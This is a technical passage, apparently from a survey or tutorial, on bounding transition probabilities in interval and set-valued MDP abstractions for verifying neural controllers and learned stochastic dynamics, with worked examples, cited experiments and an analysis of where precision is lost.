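To find the interval for moving from a source region to a target region, one computes a set that contains the mean m(x) of every state x in the source region. The upper and lower bounds of the interval are the highest and lowest probabilities of landing in the target over all means in that set.

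### Enclosing the next mean

Take the system x′ = x + u + w and the source region from 1 to 1.4. Suppose that linear bound propagation gives these limits on the network's action u in the region:

−0.5x − 0.3 ≤ u ≤ 0.6 − x.

A crude calculation keeps only the range of u, which is −1 to −0.4. Adding it to the range of x puts the mean between 0 and 1. If one substitutes the linear bounds into the dynamics first, one gets

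- x + u ≥ 0.5x − 0.3 ≥ 0.2
- x + u ≤ x + 0.6 − x = 0.6

The mean therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

The same substitution works for any linear system with mean Ax + Bu. The upper bound on the mean uses the action's upper bound where an entry of B is positive and its lower bound where the entry is negative. This gives one linear function of x below the mean and one above it, both of which are easy to maximize or minimize over a box.

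If f is nonlinear, one also has to enclose it between linear functions. For example, sin θ lies between 0.958θ and θ when θ is between 0 and 0.5 radians. Alternatively, α,β-CROWN can do both steps at once.

### From a range of means to a probability interval

In one dimension, let the noise have standard deviation σ and let the target run from a to b. The probability of landing in the target from mean m is

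P(m) = Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If m moves slightly to the right, the bell curve moves with it, so the target gains probability at its left end and loses some at its right end. The change is larger at the end closer to m. P(m) therefore rises until m reaches the target's centre and then falls symmetrically. Over a range of means, the probability is highest at the mean closest to the target's centre and lowest at the end of the range farthest from that centre.

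Suppose the target is [0, 1] and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the mean lies in [0.2, 0.6], the transition probability is highest at a mean of 0.5, where it is 0.683, and lowest at 0.2, where it is 0.601. With the looser range [0, 1], the minimum occurs at a mean of 0 or 1, and the lower limit drops to 0.477. The upper limit stays the same because both ranges contain 0.5.

| Range of the mean | Landing in [0, 1] | Landing in [1, 2] | Landing outside [−2, 2] |
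|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | [0.601, 0.683] | [0.055, 0.209] | [0.0002, 0.0026] |
| [0, 1] | [0.477, 0.683] | [0.023, 0.477] | [0.0001, 0.0228] |

The looser network bound has a larger effect on the intervals for other transitions. It more than doubles the upper limit on the probability of moving to the neighbouring region [1, 2]. If the grid covers [−2, 2], it also makes the upper limit on the probability of leaving the grid about nine times as high.

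The probability of leaving is 1 minus the probability of landing somewhere on the grid, so its upper limit is 1 minus the lowest probability of landing on the grid. One can calculate this directly by treating the whole grid as a single large target. (The formula that Adams and colleagues print for this step has the probability of landing outside where it should have the probability of landing inside. Taken literally, it would turn a small risk of leaving into near certainty.)

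When the noise is independent across state variables, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities for each axis. If the noise is correlated, one can change coordinates so that it becomes independent, with standard deviation 1 on every axis, and lay the grid in the new coordinates. The grid lines are then generally slanted in the original coordinates and may not follow the borders of the unsafe set.

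The simplest bound for several variables finds the best mean on each axis separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Mathiesen and colleagues note that this loses precision, since there may be no single state whose mean is best on every axis. For example, let the possible means form the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and let the target be the box with the first coordinate in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. With σ = 0.5 on both axes, the maximum probabilities for the two axes are 0.477 and 0.683, which gives an upper bound of 0.326. The highest probability for any mean on the diagonal is 0.228.

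Their own model stores the intervals for each axis without multiplying them. The adversary picks one distribution per axis, and the product of these distributions gives the box probabilities. This still allows the impossible combination in the example, but it excludes every joint distribution that is not a product. It also saves memory, since a source region on a grid of 100 by 100 boxes needs about 200 intervals instead of 10,000. However, the ordering algorithm no longer solves the inner maximization in one pass, so they bound it with a sequence of linear programs.

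### When the network is the model of the dynamics

Adams and colleagues developed their method for a different problem, in which nobody has equations for the system and a network trained on data takes their place. There is one network for each available action a, and the model is

x′ = Fₐ(x) + w,

where Fₐ is the network and w is Gaussian. The networks may use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh functions. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that satisfies a requirement such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.

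They compute the transition intervals as follows:

1. Change coordinates so that the noise is independent with standard deviation 1 on each axis, and divide the safe set into boxes in these coordinates.
2. For each box and action, find one linear function below the network's output and one above it.
3. Evaluate both functions at every corner of the box. At each corner, the two results span a small box that contains the network's true output there.
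4. Take the convex hull of these small boxes, the smallest convex set that contains them all.
5. Find the highest and lowest probability of landing in each target over all means in the hull.

The hull contains the mean for every state in the source box, because each state is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear function of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the function's values at the corners. In the earlier example, the bounds on the mean are 0.2 and 0.6 at x = 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 1.4, so the hull is again [0.2, 0.6]. With more variables, the hull can be a slanted shape, like the diagonal above, that fits much more closely than a box.

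The fifth step is a convex optimization problem because the logarithm of the landing probability is a concave function of the mean. Any local maximum of a concave function is also its global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the function's value approaches it. The function's minimum over the hull is at a corner, so comparing its values at the corners is enough to find it.

Solving even an easy optimization problem for every pair of regions takes a lot of computation, since 15,000 regions and three actions give 675 million combinations. Adams and colleagues therefore enclose the hull in a box, where the closest and farthest means on each axis follow directly from the rule for one dimension. All targets on the same side of this box share the same extreme points, so the program finds these points once and then only evaluates the probability formula for each target. They still use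 the exact hull for the lower limits of targets that overlap the possible means. These are the most likely targets, so a loose lower limit would probably do the most harm there.

They report three experiments on a laptop. Each starts with a coarse grid and splits the regions that contribute most to the uncertainty:

| State variables | Hidden layers and neurons per layer | Actions | Final regions | Total time |
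|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers of 20 | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car overtaking an obstacle) | 4 layers of 50 | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 layers of 100 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The abstract mentions hundreds of neurons per layer, but the largest network in these experiments has 100.

For the five-dimensional experiment, the paper lists a noise variance of 0.05 for every variable, although three of them must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. With that much noise, the system would leave the safe set with probability at least 0.2 in every step, which does not fit the near-certain success reported for many start states. The 0.05 may be the standard deviation instead.

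### When the network is the controller

Verifying a neural policy requires bounding f(x, π(x)) instead of Fₐ(x). The linear bounds on the network limit the action, and one more step propagates them through the known dynamics f. The corners, the hull and the Gaussian formula are then used in the same way as for Fₐ.

Since a trained policy leaves the designer nothing to choose, one set of intervals per region replaces the separate sets for each action.

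When f is known, the guarantee also no longer depends on how well a learned model fits the physical system. Adams and colleagues use only the most likely set of weights for each network, so their intervals do not account for the possibility that training produced a poor fit.

The two cases can also occur together. Adams and colleagues mention that their model can represent a learned system under several feedback controllers, which may also be networks. Each action then selects one of these controllers. If there is only one controller, the designer has no choice to make, and the method verifies a neural policy on a neural model.

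### Noise of other shapes

The Gaussian formula does not apply if the noise has an irregular distribution or if it multiplies the state instead of being added to it. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, divide the possible values of the noise into finitely many noise cells, each with a known probability. For a source region r and a cell c, let Reach(r, c) be the set of all next states that can follow from a state in r when the noise lies in c. The limits on the probability of moving to r′ are

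- L(r, r′) = Σ P(c), over all cells c for which Reach(r, c) lies entirely inside r′;
- U(r, r′) = Σ P(c), over all cells c for which Reach(r, c) touches r′.

If the noise falls in a cell of the first kind, the system lands in r′ from every state in r. It can land in r′ only if the noise falls in a cell of the second kind. Both limits therefore hold for every state in the region, whatever the distribution of the noise. They remain valid if one replaces Reach(r, c) by a larger set that is easier to compute. (The theorem in the 2023 paper prints the condition for the upper limit the wrong way round, but its proof has it right, and so do Gracia and Lahijanian when they restate the result.)

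To compare this with the Gaussian formula, take the mean in [0.2, 0.6], the target [0, 1] and the standard deviation 0.5 again:

| Noise cell | Next states | Relation to [0, 1] | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | Below 0 | Outside | 0.115 |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Touches | 0.230 |
| −0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 1 | Inside | 0.444 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Touches | 0.157 |
| Above 0.8 | Above 1 | Outside | 0.055 |

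The lower limit is 0.444 and the upper limit is 0.444 + 0.230 + 0.157 ≈ 0.830. The Gaussian formula gave [0.601, 0.683] for the same case, an interval less than a quarter as wide. The lower limit from noise cells is smaller because it counts only the noise values that lead into the target from every state in the region. Even the worst state, with mean 0.2, reaches the target for any noise between −0.2 and 0.8, which includes values that the lower limit leaves out.

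This makes a tight bound on the network more important than it is for Gaussian intervals. If the mean can be anywhere in [0, 1], no cell of positive width is certain to lead into the target, and the transition interval is [0, 0.954], compared with [0.477, 0.683] from the Gaussian formula.

The table uses the best possible cells. When the noise is additive, the means range over [C, D] and the target is [A, B], the system certainly lands in the target if the noise is between A − C and B − D. It can land there only if the noise is between A − D and B − C. Badly placed cells give much worse results. If every cell is 0.5 wide with borders at multiples of 0.5, the interval in the example becomes [0, 0.954], even with the tight range of means.

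Skovbekk and colleagues show that three cells per state variable are enough for the best lower bound on a transition probability, and three for the best upper bound, if the noise components are independent, the reachable sets have no holes, and each state variable always increases or always decreases as its own noise component grows. The best cells can differ from one pair of regions to the next.

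Multiplicative noise works the same way, with division in place of subtraction. Suppose a vehicle's intended speed is between 4 and 5, its actual speed is the intended speed times a random factor, and the target is 4 to 6. A factor between 4/4 = 1 and 6/5 = 1.2 leads into the target for every intended speed, and a factor between 4/5 = 0.8 and 6/4 = 1.5 does so for at least one. If the factor is uniformly distributed between 0.7 and 1.3, the transition probability interval is [0.333, 0.833].

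Such wide intervals can still give good final results if the grid is fine enough. On a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, Skovbekk and colleagues compared their method with one designed for such systems. The lower bounds on the probability of success differed by 0.0008 on average and by 0.02 at most. Harder dynamics took much longer. An abstraction of the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with chaotic motion, took 4.5 hours over a horizon of 10 steps. None of their examples has a neural controller.

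Noise cells would suit a neural controller with noisy sensors. The network then receives x + w instead of x and transforms the noise nonlinearly, so the next state is generally not Gaussian even if w is. One can treat w as an additional input and bound the network over the region and the noise cell together. The rule of three cells would usually not apply, though, because the action may rise and fall several times as the sensor error grows. One would need many small cells and a separate network analysis for each.

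### Estimating the intervals from noise samples

All these calculations require knowing the probability distribution of the noise. If it is unknown, one can estimate the intervals from samples, but they then hold with a stated level of confidence rather than with certainty. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) does this for additive noise that is independent and identically distributed across time steps.

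They aim to design a controller. Each action in their finite model represents an area around one of the regions, and the controller picks an input that would bring the system into this area if there were no noise. To verify a neural policy, one can replace this area with the set that encloses the possible means of the next state. If f is known, one can compute a noise sample from each observed transition as w = x′ − f(x, π(x)).

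For each of N noise samples, one shifts the set of means by the sample and compares it with the target. N_in is the number of samples for which the shifted set lies inside the target, and N_touch is the number for which it touches the target. These counts replace the two sums over noise cells.

The observed frequencies N_in/N and N_touch/N could be wrong by chance, so the method widens the interval with a classical formula by Clopper and Pearson from 1934. If β is the permitted probability of error for one transition,

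- the lower limit is the probability p at which N trials produce N_in or more successes with probability β/2;
- the upper limit is the probability p at which N trials produce N_touch or fewer successes with probability β/2.

If N_in is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if N_touch is N, the upper limit is 1.

The final bound is guaranteed only if all the intervals are correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, so in a model with T transitions, setting each interval's error probability β to 0.05/T gives an overall confidence of at least 95%. With 100 regions and one choice in each, T is 10,000 and β is 0.000005.

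Suppose that, in the example, 444 of 1,000 samples keep the set inside the target and 830 make it touch the target. At this confidence, the interval is about [0.37, 0.88], compared with [0.444, 0.830] if the distribution is known. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, it narrows to about [0.42, 0.85]. More samples reduce the statistical error, but not the width that comes from the size of the region.

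The 95% means that if one repeated the whole procedure with many new data sets, at least 95% of them would produce a valid model. In the remaining cases, the computed failure probability could be wrong by any amount, and one could not tell from the result.

The required number of samples grows slowly as the required confidence rises. By a standard inequality, about 2,580 samples are enough for a margin of 0.05 on each limit in this model, with a 5% overall probability of error. Reducing that probability to 0.000005% roughly doubles the number of samples to 5,340, while halving the margin quadruples it.

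Very small failure probabilities are hard to certify in this way. If none of 1,000 samples lands in an unsafe region, the upper limit on the probability of entering that region in one step is still about 0.013 in the example. Over ten steps, the bound on the failure probability could then reach 12%, even though no failure was observed. With 25,000 such samples, the one-step limit drops to about 0.0005.

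### When the dynamics are also unknown

If f is unknown, one cannot separate the noise from the rest of the motion. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, published later in 2025, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues need only observed transitions and a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that under the same input and noise, two states at distance d lead to next states at most L · d apart.

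Suppose a region is 0.4 wide, L is 1.5, and a transition starts in the middle of the region and ends at 0.5. Every other state in the region is at most 0.2 from the start, so with the same noise its next state would be at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 from 0.5, or between 0.2 and 0.8. One can therefore enclose the next states of the whole region without knowing the noise, and then count and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula as before.

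A valid L is hard to find. The paper mentions ways of estimating it from data, but these need additional assumptions about how smooth the system is. If L is too small, the guarantee fails no matter how many samples are used.

A neural policy makes this harder. Suppose that the next state changes by at most L_X per unit of the state and L_U per unit of the action, and that the action changes by at most L_π per unit of the state. For the closed-loop system, one can then use

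L = L_X + L_U · L_π.

If L_X and L_U are both 1 and L_π is 10, L is 11. Even a sample from the middle of a region then gives a set of next states eleven times as wide as the region. When the dynamics are known, linear bounds can show that the policy counteracts the motion, but a Lipschitz constant contains no information about direction. The transitions should also be collected after training, because transitions that the policy learned from are not independent of the system whose probabilities they are used to estimate.

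Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, count transitions separately for each axis, which requires the noise components to be independent. A set of next states only has to fit inside the target along one axis at a time, so more samples count towards the lower limits. There are also far fewer intervals, so each can have a larger share of the permitted error. The table shows the guaranteed probabilities of success for two of their five test systems, each at an overall confidence of 95%:

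| System | Samples per region and action | Separate intervals for all regions | Intervals for each axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot, 4 variables | 1,000 | Out of memory | 50.2% |
| Planar robot, 4 variables | 25,000 | Out of memory | 86.8% |

The planar robot has 810,000 regions and nine actions, so taking 1,000 samples for each region-action pair requires 7.3 billion transitions. A real robot would need about 230 years to collect them at one transition per second. The experiments used a simulator and treated its equations as unknown. Verifying one fixed policy would take a ninth of the data, which is still far too much to collect on a physical robot.

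Sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so every upper limit on a transition probability is positive, and many lower limits are zero. Such models are unstable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues, but this causes no difficulty over a finite horizon.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, learn the next-state distributions without counting transitions region by region. They represent a distribution by a smooth function, its mean embedding. To obtain it, one places a bell-shaped bump, called a kernel, at each possible next state and averages the bumps according to their probabilities. The embedding for a new state x is then estimated as

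Σ βᵢ(x) · k(·, xᵢ′),

where k(·, xᵢ′) is the bump at the i-th observed next state and the weight βᵢ(x) depends on how similar x is to the observed starting states. Data from one part of the state space can thus help to estimate transitions in another.

The distance between two embeddings measures how much the distributions differ. With enough samples, the estimated embedding is within a chosen distance of the true one at a stated confidence. For two states in the same region, the distance between their distributions has a bound proportional to the Lipschitz constant and to the distance between the states. The ambiguity sets have to allow for both the estimation error and this variation within a region. The finite model is a more general uncertain MDP than an interval MDP, because these sets do not give each transition probability a separate interval.

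This approach also assumes that the true embedding belongs to the family of functions that the kernel can represent, which is hard to check. The paper tests the method on a temperature control problem without a neural policy.

### Controllers that rely on cameras

A camera-based controller adds another unknown, because no simple equation gives the image the camera will produce in a given state. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model uncertain images as geometric transformations to bound the possible images for a set of states. They use these bounds to enclose the states that the closed-loop system can reach, but do not compute probabilities.

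*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses interval MDPs for systems in which a neural network interprets the sensor data. Intervals are a natural way to describe the network's errors. In the cruise control problem, for example, tests might show that the network has a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 of overestimating a gap of 5 to 6 metres by more than 1 metre. The model could then include a transition with this probability interval, in which the car acts on the overestimated gap.

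Such an interval is valid only for conditions like those in the tests. If the tests were run in clear weather, the true error rate in fog could be far above 0.03. Peper and colleagues therefore combine the verification model with a statistical check of the perception network, so that the guarantee adapts when conditions differ from the original data. They evaluated the method on an artificial perception model and on the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

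## Where precision is lost

A sound upper bound can still be far above the true failure probability. At several points, the method replaces an exact quantity with a larger one that is easier to compute, and each replacement can raise the final bound.

### One bound, step by step

Take a region of the cruise control problem where the policy is random, and let x run from 0 to 1 across it. Suppose the logit is 2 + x for braking and x/2 for accelerating. The probability of accelerating is then 1 / (1 + exp(2 + x/2)), which is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.119. Suppose also that braking is always safe and that, after accelerating, the system fails within the remaining steps with probability at most 0.2. The true failure probability is then at most 0.119 · 0.2 = 0.024, but the method can easily arrive at 0.134:

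| What raises the bound | Probability of accelerating | Probability of failing afterwards | Bound | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact values) | 0.119 | 0.2 | 0.024 | – |
| Relaxation of the network | 0.182 | 0.2 | 0.036 | Exact bounds from a mixed-integer program |
| Separate bounds on the logits | 0.269 | 0.2 | 0.054 | Bounds on the differences between logits |
| A box around the next states | 0.269 | 0.3 | 0.081 | A shape that fits more closely |
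| One value for a whole region | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | Smaller regions |

The relaxation in this example loosens every bound on a logit by 0.25 and every bound on the difference between the two logits by 0.5. The braking logit is always at least 2 higher than the accelerating one, but the relaxation guarantees a gap of only 1.5, so the upper bound on the probability of accelerating is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.182.

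If the program bounds each logit separately, it finds a braking logit of at least 1.75 and an accelerating logit of at most 0.75. These extremes occur at opposite ends of the region, but the softmax formula combines them, as it did for the two equal logits earlier. The mixed-integer programs of Bacci and Parker avoid the relaxation loss but not the loss from combining these extremes, so their method would give 0.182 here.

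A box around the next states also contains points that the system cannot reach, and some of these may be more dangerous than the reachable ones. The loss of precision is especially large when the motion rotates the region. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If every step turns the previous box by 45 degrees, the area doubles each time, and after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the area of the original square. Octagons avoid this loss because they fit the turned square exactly.

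On a fixed grid, boxes do not grow from step to step in this way, because the model records only which grid regions the next states touch. But each region has a single value, that of its worst state. For example, the system may be able to reach only one corner of a region, where the failure probability is 0.3. If the probability at the opposite corner is 0.5, the bound uses 0.5. That 0.5 comes from the same calculation with one step fewer, so it may already include losses of every kind in the table.

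### An adversary who chooses afresh

Merging states into regions also loses the connection between one step and the next. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis et al., 2025) describes a point that moves around a circle, advancing at each step by a quarter turn plus a random amount of up to a twentieth of a turn. Let region A be the first quarter of the circle and region B the rest, with positions measured in turns from the start of A. A point that starts in A lies between 0.25 and 0.55 after one step and between 0.5 and 0.85 after two. Both ranges are in B, so the probability of being back in A after two steps is 0.

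The interval model gives an upper bound of 1. From some points in B, such as 0.8, the next step always ends in A, and from others, such as 0.3, it never does. The transition from B to A therefore has the interval [0, 1]. The real system might enter B at 0.3, but the adversary can choose the next transition as if the system were at 0.8.

The remedy is to include earlier regions in the finite model's states. For a point that has just come from A, the model then covers only positions between 0.25 and 0.55, none of which leads back to A. This makes the model larger, because n regions and a memory of ℓ regions can give n^ℓ states. Banse and colleagues tested memories of one, two and three regions on a linear system with Gaussian noise and 25 regions, where the longest memory allows 15,625 states. A longer memory brought the model closer to the true distribution for most horizons up to 100 steps.

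Their model, however, has one estimated probability per transition and a separate error bound, so it is not an interval MDP. The bound is the smaller of two limits. One grows with the horizon as errors accumulate, and the other shrinks because the system and the model both settle into the same long-run distribution. The bound covers where the system is after k steps, not whether it failed along the way.

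Bacci and Parker's forward unfolding keeps some information about the path taken, because each new region encloses only the states that can follow from its parent. A containment check discards some of this information.

### How the losses add up

The combined effect over k steps depends on how much freedom the adversary has in each step. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next regions. It equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between any two distributions the adversary may pick in the same region.

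In the earlier example with the intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6], two of the allowed distributions are (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Turning the first into the second means moving 0.4 of the probability out of the middle region. No other allowed pair is further apart, so δ is 0.4.

Narrow intervals do not guarantee a small δ. Suppose a region has 100 successors, each with the probability interval [0.005, 0.015]. The adversary can give 0.015 to any 50 of them and 0.005 to the rest. Swapping the two groups moves 50 · 0.01 = 0.5 of the probability, so δ is 0.5 although no interval is wider than 0.01. This matters under Gaussian noise, where a region can have thousands of successors.

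Now let V_max(j, r) and V_min(j, r) be the highest and lowest failure probability over j steps, and let G(j) be the largest difference between them in any region. Assume that the regions follow the border of the unsafe set, so that both calculations start from the same values and G(0) = 0. If p is the distribution that produces the maximum in region r and q the one that produces the minimum, then

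V_max(j, r) − V_min(j, r) = Σ p(r′) · [V_max(j − 1, r′) − V_min(j − 1, r′)] + Σ [p(r′) − q(r′)] · V_min(j − 1, r′).

The sum with p alone is an average of gaps over j − 1 steps, so it is at most G(j − 1). The sum with p − q is the change in the expected value when one moves from q to p. This moves at most δ of the probability between values that lie between 0 and 1, so the change is at most δ. Therefore G(j) ≤ G(j − 1) + δ, and after k steps

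G(k) ≤ kδ.

With δ = 0.05 and k = 20, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the tighter bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ for Markov chains, and a similar argument works here. The distributions p and q agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability. The shared part contributes at most G(j − 1) per unit of probability, and the rest at most 1, so G(j) ≤ (1 − δ) · G(j − 1) + δ. For the same numbers, the gap is at most 0.64.

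δ and k alone do not give a tighter bound. For example, suppose the system fails from some region with a probability in [0, 0.05] at each step and otherwise stays there. Over 20 steps, the lowest failure probability is 0 and the highest is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

### Why measured gaps are often smaller

Moving probability between two regions has little effect if their failure probabilities are similar. The δ term in the derivation can therefore shrink to δ times the difference between the highest and lowest values among the possible next regions. If those values differ by at most 0.1 and δ is 0.05, each step adds at most 0.005, and 20 steps add at most 0.1 instead of 1. The convergence proof in Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 paper likewise adds up one-step errors measured on the actual value functions.

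The gap also stops growing for runs that have already ended. If at least a fifth of the remaining runs reach the goal or an unsafe state at each step, whatever the adversary does, then G(j) ≤ 0.8 · G(j − 1) + δ. The gap then never exceeds 5δ, or 0.25 in the example, however long the horizon. Because δ describes the worst region, it overstates the loss for a system that rarely goes there.

In Bacci and Parker's experiments, the gap between the upper bound and the true failure probability was much smaller than the limit. In their cruise control problem, they allowed a probability spread of up to 0.33 within each part of a region. Even if δ were no larger than that, the sharper limit over seven steps would be 0.94. Their best upper bound on the failure probability was 0.031, so the gap was at most 0.031. For a bouncing ball, they allowed a spread of 0.1 over 20 steps and still obtained an upper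 bound of exactly 0, because none of the regions within the horizon touched the unsafe set and so the adversary's choice of probabilities made no difference.

Bian and Abate compared a guaranteed error bound with the actual error in a model of the weather at a resort, where the chance of rain depends on the humidity and on whether it rained the day before. They built a finite model by dividing the humidity range into 1,000 intervals with one representative point each. The finite model differed from the original by at most 0.001 per step, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.003 in the probability of two rainy days in a row within three days. The finite model gave 0.3654 and the exact value is 0.3658, so the actual error was about 0.0004.

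### Distributions that the system cannot produce

Intervals also lose precision because they bound the probability of each next region separately. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a linear system whose uniform noise they divide into five cells of probability 1/5 each. From region 1, the noise shifts the next state along a row of six regions, and each cell's reachable set straddles the border between two neighboring regions. Cell 1 leads to region 1 or 2, cell 2 to region 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5, which leads to region 5 or 6.

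No reachable set lies inside a single region, so all six lower limits are 0. Regions 1 and 6 each touch one reachable set, which gives them an upper limit of 1/5. The four regions between them touch two each and have an upper limit of 2/5. These intervals allow the distribution

(1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0),

which the real system cannot produce. Whenever the noise falls in cell 5, the next state is in region 5 or 6, so these two regions together have probability at least 1/5 from every state in region 1.

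The true probability of landing in regions 1 to 3 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because cells 1 and 2 always lead there and cells 4 and 5 never do. The interval MDP gives only the trivial bounds 0 and 1, because it allows both the impossible distribution, which makes the probability 1, and its mirror image, which makes it 0.

### Multi-interval MDPs

A multi-interval MDP adds limits on the combined probability of several next regions. For every set Q on a chosen list, a distribution p must satisfy

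L(r, Q) ≤ Σ p(r′) ≤ U(r, Q), with the sum over all r′ in Q.

If the model has several choices, each has its own limits. As with a single region, L is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable sets lie inside Q, and U is the total probability of the cells whose reachable sets touch Q. If the list contains only single regions, the result is an ordinary interval MDP.

In the example, adding the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 rules out the impossible distribution, since regions 5 and 6 now need at least 1/5 between them. The range for landing in regions 1 to 3 narrows to [0.2, 0.8]. Adding the overlapping pairs 2–3 and 4–5 does not narrow it further. The distribution (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0) satisfies every limit, although regions 4 to 6 should receive at least 0.4 from cells 4 and 5. The 0.2 in region 5 counts twice, once towards the pair 4–5 and once towards the pair 5–6. (Gracia and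 Lahijanian split one region to show that such pairs are not enough, but the original six already show it.)

A limit on the combined probability of regions 4, 5 and 6 would solve the problem here. Limits on every possible set of regions would solve it in general, but n regions have 2ⁿ sets. The ordering algorithm also doesn't work when sets overlap, so the solver would need a linear program for each region, choice and step. The model of Mathiesen and colleagues instead reduces the loss from separate intervals by using one distribution per axis.

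### Set-valued MDPs

A set-valued MDP keeps the noise cells in the model. For a region r and a noise cell c, let Q(r, c) be the set of all regions that Reach(r, c) touches. The model gives this set the exact probability P(c), and the adversary decides how to divide P(c) among its members. The allowed distributions are therefore

p(r′) = Σ P(c) · θ(c, r′), with the sum over all noise cells c,

where θ(c, ·) can be any distribution over Q(r, c). To maximize the failure probability, the adversary puts all of P(c) on the worst member of each set. With one choice per region, robust value iteration becomes

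V(j, r) = Σ P(c) · max over r′ in Q(r, c) of V(j − 1, r′).

The solver only has to find the highest value in each set, without sorting or solving linear programs. Katz and colleagues used the same kind of step for aircraft collision avoidance. In the example, if regions 1 to 3 have the value 1 and the others 0, the maximum is 0.2 · (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.6 and the minimum is 0.2 · (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.4. The model therefore gives the same range as the direct calculation from the noise cells.

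For the same regions and noise cells, a set-valued MDP never gives a looser bound than an interval or multi-interval MDP. To see why, take any distribution that the set-valued model allows and any set Q of next regions:

- If Reach(r, c) lies inside Q, every region it touches belongs to Q, so cell c contributes all of its probability to Q. The total for Q is therefore at least L(r, Q).
- If Reach(r, c) does not touch Q, cell c contributes nothing. The total is therefore at most U(r, Q).

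The distribution thus satisfies every limit in the other two models. The adversary in the set-valued model can choose only distributions that the other two also allow, so it cannot reach a higher maximum or a lower minimum. The backward recursion preserves this order at every step.

The comparison assumes that the intervals come from the noise cells. For additive Gaussian noise, an interval MDP can use the exact formula instead. In the earlier example with five noise cells, this gave an interval less than a quarter as wide as the range allowed by a set-valued MDP with those cells.

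Set-valued MDPs do not remove other losses of precision. As in the method of Katz and colleagues, the adversary can still combine outcomes that no single state could produce. For a random policy with two actions, set-valued MDPs are no more precise than interval MDPs. Such a policy has at most two possible next regions from each part of a region, so the limits on one probability determine the limits on the other.

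### Precision, time and memory in experiments

Gracia and Lahijanian compared the models on three kinds of system, using the same uniform grid and noise cells for each model. They ran everything in MATLAB on a single processor thread. They measured precision by the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, averaged over all safe regions outside the goal.

Two of the systems are unicycles, simple models of a wheeled robot, which have to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. The program designs a controller for them and then bounds its probability of success. The remaining system regulates the temperature of several rooms. Its controller is a fixed look-up table, and the task is to verify that the temperatures stay within their limits for 15 steps. The table shows the results for the finest grid or noise division of each unicycle and for the largest number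 of rooms:

| System | Finite model | Average gap | Building the model (minutes) | Solving it (minutes) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D unicycle: 5,626 states, 145 noise cells | Interval | 0.048 | 2.4 | 16.9 | 0.58 |
| | Set-valued | 0.020 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| 3D unicycle: 27,001 states, 101 noise cells | Interval | 0.497 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 0.55 |
| | Set-valued | 0.260 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 0.96 |
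| Four rooms: 20,737 states, 257 noise cells | Interval | 0.150 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| | Set-valued | 0.021 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.54 |

Of these problems, the four-room one is closest to verifying a trained policy, because its controller is fixed in advance. For 100 randomly chosen start regions, the interval MDP guarantees an average probability of 0.857 of staying within the limits, and the set-valued MDP guarantees 0.975. The simulated probability was 1.000, so nearly all of the 14% risk in the interval bound comes from the finite model. The difference between the models grows with the number of rooms, since going from two rooms to four raises the gap from 0.031 to 0.150 for the interval MDP but only from 0.013 to 0.021 for the set-valued MDP.

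Interval MDPs take less computation to solve and less memory to store in the two larger problems. A reachable set that straddles a border on every axis touches 4 regions in two dimensions and 16 in four. Neighbouring noise cells lead to many of the same regions. A set-valued model lists these regions again for each cell, whereas an interval MDP stores each next region only once. On the fine two-dimensional grid, the sets are small enough that the set-valued model needs less computation and memory and is also more precise.

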